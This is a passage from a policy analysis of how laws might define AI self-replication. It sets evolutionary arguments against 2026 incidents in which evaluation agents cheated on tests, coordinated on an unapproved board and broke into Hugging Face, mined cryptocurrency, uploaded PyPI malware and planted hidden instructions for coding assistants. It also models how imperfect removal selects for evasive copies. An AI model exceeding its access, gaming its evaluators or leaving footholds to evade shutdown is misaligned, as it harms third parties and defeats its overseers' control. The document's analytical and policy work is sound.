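The inheritance condition in Hendrycks's argument is easy to meet. Later systems only have to resemble earlier ones, whether because developers copied them, imitated them, or reused their training data. Many harmless products meet this condition too, including web browsers, which are Hendrycks's own example. Chrome's design spread so successfully that Microsoft built its newer browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology. Hendrycks sees more danger in the evolution of agents because they can act flexibly and influence the world directly. Lewontin's conditions therefore can't show by themselves that a population is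 dangerous. The argument also depends on competition rewarding selfish behaviour more than people punish it.

### Dogs, aircraft and domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich dispute that last step. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs vary, inherit traits and have different numbers of puppies, yet many breeds are gentle because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. By this standard, current AI is domesticated, because people decide which models to build and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild.

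A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. But Boudry and Friederich argue that competition doesn't have to make a technology less safe. Airlines compete hard, yet flying became much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished companies for accidents. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and even its developers don't fully understand it.

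Another objection is that an intelligent agent might work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the agent is already selfish, which is what the evolutionary argument was supposed to explain. That is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because a regulator has to worry about deceptive agents however they became deceptive.

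Their case depends on people controlling which systems reproduce and being able to recognise unwanted traits, and neither is certain. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, often cheated when METR tested it. A developer that kept only the highest-scoring agents, without noticing how they got their scores, could breed agents that are better at cheating, even with full control over reproduction.

This disagreement also affects how much a ban on self-replication could achieve. If Hendrycks is right, selection can happen through companies' ordinary decisions about which models to develop and buy. A company would have authorized every copy, so the ban would not address most of the problem. A ban aimed at systems that reproduce outside human control would be much more useful if Boudry and Friederich are right that the danger begins there.

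### Evolvable AI

The debate resumed in April 2026, when *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Evolvable AI* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. *Evolvable AI* warns that systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current research. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

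Small versions of the ecosystem scenario have existed for decades. In Tierra, a simulated world, short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry says in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such experiments have produced parasites, deception and arms races. The programs in Tierra are far simpler than a language model, so harmful strategies can evolve without much intelligence.

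Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. Farmers mostly selected for traits such as coat colour or sugar content, which did not make animals and plants harder to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, which may help a system escape control. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any human at chess without becoming harder to control. But an agent with general skills, unlike a chess program, may be able to act on the people and computers that supervise it. Müller and colleagues' argument is also incomplete, because a greater ability to escape is not the same as a tendency to do so.

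Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry replies that countless medieval farmers bred crops without any central plan, and that breeders with different tastes produced very different dogs, so having many people do the selecting makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. This argument is reasonable as long as people choose which AIs spread, but it wouldn't apply to copies that spread without anyone wanting them.

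*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites the Fudan and Palisade experiments as evidence that the threat is near. It acknowledges that the self-replication in those experiments is "not yet a consequence of evolution". It also describes one Fudan system as copying itself without explicit prompting, despite receiving a shutdown notice. Boudry still thinks the three researchers exaggerate how close the danger is, but in *What Does AI Want?* he endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents into the wild.

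### Does trying to stop copies make them harder to stop?

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, warns in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. A simple calculation supports this but also shows why strong control can still work.

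Suppose each copy makes two new ones and then stops, and investigators remove some of the new copies before they can reproduce. One copy in 1,000 has a change that lets it evade a tenth of the attempts that would have removed an ordinary copy.

| Ordinary copies removed | Changed copies removed | Generations until changed copies are half | Ordinary copies left per parent | Changed copies left per parent |
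|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 73 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 81% | 11 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 89.1% | 3 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Stricter control makes the evasive copies a large share of the population much sooner. But when investigators remove 90 per cent, neither kind of copy replaces itself. A population of 1,000 shrinks to one or two copies after four generations, even as the evasive copies' share of it grows.

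Control can therefore be imperfect, as long as it keeps even the most evasive copies from replacing themselves. If a change let copies evade half the removal attempts, the removal rate for those copies would fall from 90 per cent to 45 per cent, and their number would grow by 10 per cent per generation. Such a change is more likely to arise in a large population, so investigators would do better to remove as many copies as they can early than to remove a few at a time for months.

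### Evolution as a legal test

A ban on any AI system that met Lewontin's conditions would prohibit useful research. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, meets all three by design. It selects an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry notes that people chose the tests, two sets of programming problems, and that the agents' scores largely determine which of them produce offspring. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, describes the system and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as largely confined to sandboxes under human oversight. A ban could exempt AlphaEvolve because it evolves computer programs, such as methods of calculation, and not AI agents, but that exemption wouldn't cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which does evolve agents.

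| Case | Do the copies vary? | Do their copies inherit the differences? | Do some reproduce more because of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's 100 replicas | No | No | No |
| Refund agents that pass on their notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, through test scores |
| Fine-tuned versions of a popular open-weight model | Yes | Yes, if people build on them | Yes, through users' choices |
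| One exact copy on a stranger's server | No | No | No |

The last row shows the opposite fault. One escaped copy could break into computers or commit fraud without changing, and it could produce thousands of identical copies if it earned enough to pay for them. Most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation, as Boudry and Friederich point out, and viruses still do a lot of damage.

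The third condition would also be hard to prove in court. Investigators would need to follow about 1,600 copies of each kind through a generation to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10 per cent reproductive advantage at the usual standard of statistical significance. By the time they had the evidence, the population could be out of control. Variation and inheritance are easier to prove, because an inspector can compare two agents' files and check what each passes on.

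A legislature could exempt evolution under human control, which would permit the Darwin Gödel Machine. But a court would then have to decide whether people had authorized the copying and could stop it, so evolution would no longer be the main test.

### Requiring exact copies or controlling what they inherit

The evolutionary criterion may be more useful as an additional safety rule than as a definition of self-replication. For example, a rule could require copies to be exact. The operator's software would compare the fingerprints of each copy's weights, prompt, tools and starting memory with those of an approved version, and refuse to start the copy if any differed. Copies made by an autoscaler would always pass this check, but subagents would fail because each gets its own instructions. The rule should therefore apply only to copies that can keep running after the job that created them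 ends.

A drawback of exact copies is that they share every weakness. Hendrycks mentions that farmers plant different seed varieties so that one disease can't destroy a whole field. A message that tricked one of the company's replicas would probably trick the other 99. The company could reduce this risk by running several approved versions.

Another rule would let agents learn but would restrict what they pass on. A refund agent could use its note about splitting jobs for as long as it ran, but later agents would receive the note only after the operator approved it. An agent could still give a subagent instructions if they expired with the job. The rule would have to cover shared folders, because an agent can read notes there from agents that didn't launch it. It should also cover training data that one model produces for another, since a student model can inherit traits from its teacher.

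Rana and Singh propose records that would help to enforce this. Developers of high-impact agents would record the lineage of each version's prompts, memories, tools and model changes, and give each version a signature they could revoke. Before release, they would also assess whether the system can create instances, keep changes, generate new ones, face pressures that favour some versions, and reach outside services. Many ordinary business agents would have all five properties, so having them is a better reason for closer inspection than for a ban. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of those they list are flat requirements without figures, such as no unsupervised self-deployment.

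The operator of the refund service could review the agents' notes once a week instead of checking each one as it was written, keep the useful ones and restart all 1,000 agents with the same approved memory. If agents started new agents daily and a bad note gave those carrying it a 10 per cent advantage, the number of agents with the note would grow from one to about two before the next reset.

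## How would each definition have judged real incidents?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents began passing notes to one another on a message board that nobody had approved, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. This section tests the six definitions against that attack and three other incidents. It also applies them to two ordinary cases, a growing chatbot service and a public release of model weights, to see whether they would also prohibit routine work.

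### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave each agent a task from ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

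METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. About 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them (22 per cent), and OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, discovered each other, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them, though METR understands that no such check existed.

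The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, mostly hoping to learn about the scorer. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands in 41 worker processes on its production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster, and took credentials, private data and four private code repositories. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, because many of the agents had stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but thinks something outside the agents ended their runs.

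OpenAI learned about its part in this surprisingly late. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first got in, OpenAI told Hugging Face about some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. There had been an earlier warning on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop.

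OpenAI had started all 1,200 agents, so a ban on unauthorized copies wouldn't have applied. A limit on subagents wouldn't have helped either. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and nine of the 30 agents METR sampled at random had received work traceable to it. But it had recruited agents that were already running, so by the usual way of counting it had no subagents.

That coordinator had taken over from another agent with the same task, which had much less of its computing budget left and sent over its notes. This resembles functional copying because one agent continued another's project. But the first agent found a successor that OpenAI had already supplied, rather than making one.

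Habits also spread between agents. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and another inspected it about seven minutes later and copied the idea. Useful habits therefore varied, passed from agent to agent and became more common, but they didn't give any agent more descendants, because the agents weren't creating new agents. The clearest selection had happened earlier, in training, which can evidently produce unwanted behaviour without any system copying itself. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply during one of the research model's training runs.

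The agents showed little interest in their own survival. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to end their runs so that the others could learn from the result. Some left small programs behind to report on the scorer after the agents had finished, and METR counted 351 messages connected with this. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access. No agent had kept running to make this possible. A ban on persistence that covered only running agents would miss these leftovers, which let new agents continue where the old ones had stopped.

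The definition based on shutdown is harder to apply. OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, and by 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down. Six days later it found another version still running with little traffic. That version hadn't escaped, but OpenAI's failure to notice it showed that the company didn't have a complete inventory of the models on its own machines.

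METR's account deserves some caution because its team had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records. The main numbers are probably sound, since they come from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, but the classifications of motives are less certain.

### Anthropic's six runs

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own hacking evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and all three mistakenly acted as if they were still in a simulation.

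Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet while working in or with an outside company's test environment, then gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online, and that six were affected (about one in 23,500).

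In one incident that looks at first like replication, a Claude model wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Willison (2026) explains on his blog that a security company which routinely installs and scans new packages installed this one, and the code sent credentials back to Claude. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic's Claude breached 3 orgs, uploaded PyPI malware during tests* (2026) reports that PyPI's automated defences removed the package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems.

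The package's code spread to those 15 systems, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claude did. That would have required copying its weights to machines powerful enough to run them. The package apparently didn't copy itself either. Other people's software downloaded it onto new machines. A law against malicious software fits this incident better than a ban on AI self-replication.

A slightly different package could change the answer. If it had contained Claude's scaffold, instructions and notes, and a way to pay for access to the model, each of the 15 systems could have run something very close to the original agent while the weights stayed at Anthropic. A definition based on weights would still treat that as ordinary malware, but one based on functional copying would not.

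### Nineteen actions on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem from 25 to 28 July. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the test's scope in 10 of the runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had broken out of a sandbox. It had also turned off the developers' safety filters for hacking.

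The agents contacted real people with malicious files, planted hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems, and left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, the attempts failed and caused no known harm. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

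The institute recorded misbehaviour in about 8 per cent of its runs, compared with about 0.004 per cent of Anthropic's. This roughly 2,000-fold difference doesn't measure how careless each organisation was, because the institute's agents all had internet access from the start and the institute counted a wider range of misbehaviour, including failed attempts.

The hidden instructions are the part closest to replication. They were an ordinary attack if they only told a coding assistant to reveal a password, but an attempt to get another system to carry on the agent's work if they told it to continue the agent's own task and recruit further assistants. The published summaries don't give enough detail to tell which. The reusable accounts raise a similar question about persistence, since an account has no effect until a later agent finds it.

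### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In the fourth incident, an agent being trained by a team affiliated with Alibaba reportedly diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the system used to train the team's ROME model. One part runs the training across many practice environments at once, another runs those environments in sandboxes, and a third manages what passes between the model and its surroundings. The developers had therefore given the agent both tools and somewhere to run programs.

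A mining program can't do an agent's work, so no copying of either kind took place. But the agent used GPUs for something outside its task, which the broader definition of acquiring resources is meant to cover. It didn't have to rent or break into anything to get them.

Mining can earn money, so this is the only one of the four incidents in which an agent's actions might directly have paid for more computing. If the proceeds would have gone to an account that the agent could spend from, the incident would be a serious warning, because it would be a small step towards a system that pays for itself. If the mining was only a pointless habit picked up in training, it was a bug that wasted the developer's GPUs. Nobody has publicly established which explanation is correct.

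### Two ordinary cases

For comparison, suppose a chatbot company's autoscaler raises the number of model replicas from 40 in the morning to 120 by noon, then lowers it again in the evening, all without a request from any model. The company pays for the machines and has set a maximum of 150 replicas.

Suppose also that a developer publishes the weights of a capable model and 10,000 people download them. Some run the model unchanged, some fine-tune it, and some forget they have it. The licence allows all of this, and no model does anything to cause it.

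### The verdicts

The table applies one version of each definition to all six cases. "Yes" means that the definition would prohibit what happened.

The authorization rule prohibits an AI system from copying itself without express permission. The shutdown rule prohibits anyone from running or releasing copies that no accountable party could find and stop. The resource rule covers anything a system uses beyond its operator's allocation for the task. The persistence rule covers a system that keeps running, or arranges to be restarted, after its task, permission or supervision has ended. The functional copying definition applies only if the system makes the successor on its own initiative, and the heritable variation definition requires all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

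An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on undisclosed or unconfirmed facts.

| Case | Authorization | Shutdown | Resources | Persistence | Functional copying | Heritable variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | No, OpenAI started every agent | Possibly*, OpenAI found one version late | Yes, agents used outside accounts and machines | Possibly*, supervision may have lapsed | No, the successor was already running | No, habits spread but agents didn't multiply |
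| Anthropic's evaluations | No, only a package spread | No, no model is known to have left | Yes, models entered three organisations' systems | Unclear*, their access may have outlasted the runs | No, the package couldn't do Claude's work | No, the package had no known variants |
| AISI's live-internet runs | No, nobody reported a copy | No, AISI contained the agents within about an hour of discovery | Yes, agents used accounts outside the task | Unclear*, later agents could reuse what remained | Unclear*, it depends on the hidden instructions | No, AISI started every run |
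| Alibaba mining | No, mining isn't copying | Probably not*, the developers supplied the machines | Yes, the agent used GPUs meant for training | Unclear*, mining may have outlasted the task | No, a miner can't replace an agent | No, one model in training isn't a population |
| Autoscaler | No, the company set the limit | No, the autoscaler tracks every replica | No, the company pays for the machines | No, extra replicas stop when traffic falls | No, it follows a preset rule | No, every replica loads the same file |
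| Open-weight release | No, the licence allows copying | Yes, nobody can stop every copy | No, users supply the machines | No, stored files don't run by themselves | No, people do the fine-tuning | Yes, people build on the versions they prefer |

Only the resource rule prohibits all four incidents and allows both ordinary cases. The authorization rule allows everything in the table. The shutdown and heritable variation rules give the most awkward results, because the only case either rule clearly prohibits is the release of open weights, in which no AI system did anything.

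### Why the resource rule does so well

The resource rule's good result depends partly on its wording. An earlier version would have prohibited systems from acquiring resources only if they did so *for their own continued operation*. The Hugging Face agents were trying to cheat on a test, and some were willing to end their runs to help others do it. When METR classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer's code, in information about it or in direct access to it. METR's list of motives didn't include continuing to run. The narrower version would not have prohibited the Hugging Face attack, and its verdict on the mining case would have depended on where the money went.

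The broader version covers all the incidents because it is close to an ordinary rule against hacking and misusing an employer's equipment. The authorization rule would cover them too if it applied to every unauthorized act, not only unauthorized copying. A person who used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems would risk prosecution under the American hacking law. When an agent does the same without anyone telling it to, there may be nobody to prosecute, and a new offence of self-replication wouldn't change that.

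The choice of cases also favours the resource rule. Three of the four incidents come from tests of hacking ability, in which the agents had orders to break into something and developers had weakened or removed some safeguards, so it isn't surprising that the agents mostly broke rules about access. Incidents from companies' internal research clusters, where agents can keep starting programs without using anyone else's password, might favour the rules on authorization or persistence.

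Investigators also tend to miss what they aren't looking for. Anthropic searched runs in which a model could have reached the internet, so its review would not have found an extra copy that never left Anthropic's machines. The hidden copy in METR's scenario of a minimal rogue deployment would be of that kind.

The persistence column has an asterisk for every incident. To fill it in, an outsider would need to know when each agent's permission ended, what it had left running, and whether anybody was receiving alerts. OpenAI has disclosed more of this information than the others. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which suggests that nobody was effectively supervising them at the time. If so, a persistence rule that counted the loss of supervision would have required OpenAI to pause the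 agents before the attack began. This is probably the best result for any definition other than the resource rule.

### Did any model copy its own weights to a new host?

No published account of these four incidents describes a model doing so. OpenAI reports that the agents took credentials, data and code, and created accounts and programs. It does not report that they took the weights of the models they ran on. Anthropic's package contained code for stealing credentials. AISI recorded messages, files, hidden instructions and accounts. The Alibaba agent reportedly ran a mining program.

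The evidence is weaker for some periods than for others. METR's investigation covered events up to 13 July, and almost all the records it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. On 19 July agents gained much wider access to part of OpenAI's research systems, including administrator control of a cluster and credentials for a service that stores secrets. OpenAI's own account is the only public evidence for that day, and it doesn't say whether the agents could have used this access to reach any model's weights. OpenAI later locked down the research model's weights and began changing the keys that protect them, but these would be sensible precautions whether or not agents had reached the weights.

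Some of the agents probably came closer to being able to replicate than these outcomes suggest. At Hugging Face, they controlled other people's servers and could run programs on them, and the company stores models that anyone may download. An agent that wanted an independent successor could have tried to start an open-weight model there and give it the board's notes. That would have been functional copying, even though the new system would have been much weaker than OpenAI's model. There is no sign that any agent tried this, and the most likely reason is that another model would not have helped it pass the test.

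None of these incidents would therefore have violated a ban aimed only at copying. OpenAI could have complied with such a ban while its agents spent three days inside another company's systems. The Hugging Face attack involved no such copying, though politicians may well present a ban as a response to it because it made the danger seem real. Legislators would do more to prevent a repeat by requiring better isolation for hacking tests and faster reactions to alerts.

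### A ban before the first case

Supporters of a ban on copying can reply that it is meant to apply before anything like this happens. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The post is about the attack in general, but the same argument applies to copying. If the first model to escape can't be found again, a law passed only after the first case will be too late to deal with it.

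The timing of the attack supports them. OpenAI needed nine days to connect the break-in with its own agents. In Palisade's laboratory test, an open-weight model made a working copy of itself about every 54 minutes. At that rate, even a model that made only one copy at a time could have moved through 240 machines before its developer knew anything was wrong. The laboratory conditions were far easier than real ones, but even if each copy took ten times as long, the developer would still have found out much too late.

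A ban on something nobody has done would not be unusual either. Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001, and few people consider the law pointless because no confirmed case existed then or has appeared since.

Parliament could ban human cloning without disrupting anyone's work because hospitals don't routinely clone people. Companies, however, copy models all the time, and the copying that worries people differs from the rest mainly in who started it, who can stop it and whose machines it uses. Without a real case, legislators have to guess which of these differences will matter, and a wrong guess could outlaw open-weight models while leaving the first dangerous copy legal.

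The reply is still a persuasive argument for acting early, but it is less persuasive as an argument for prohibiting only the finished copy, because such a rule can't be enforced until the copy exists. To act before the first case, the law would have to cover earlier steps, such as giving an agent access to its own weights, leaving it able to start programs on outside machines, or ignoring an alert that it has found a way out. Those steps occurred, at least in part, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face.
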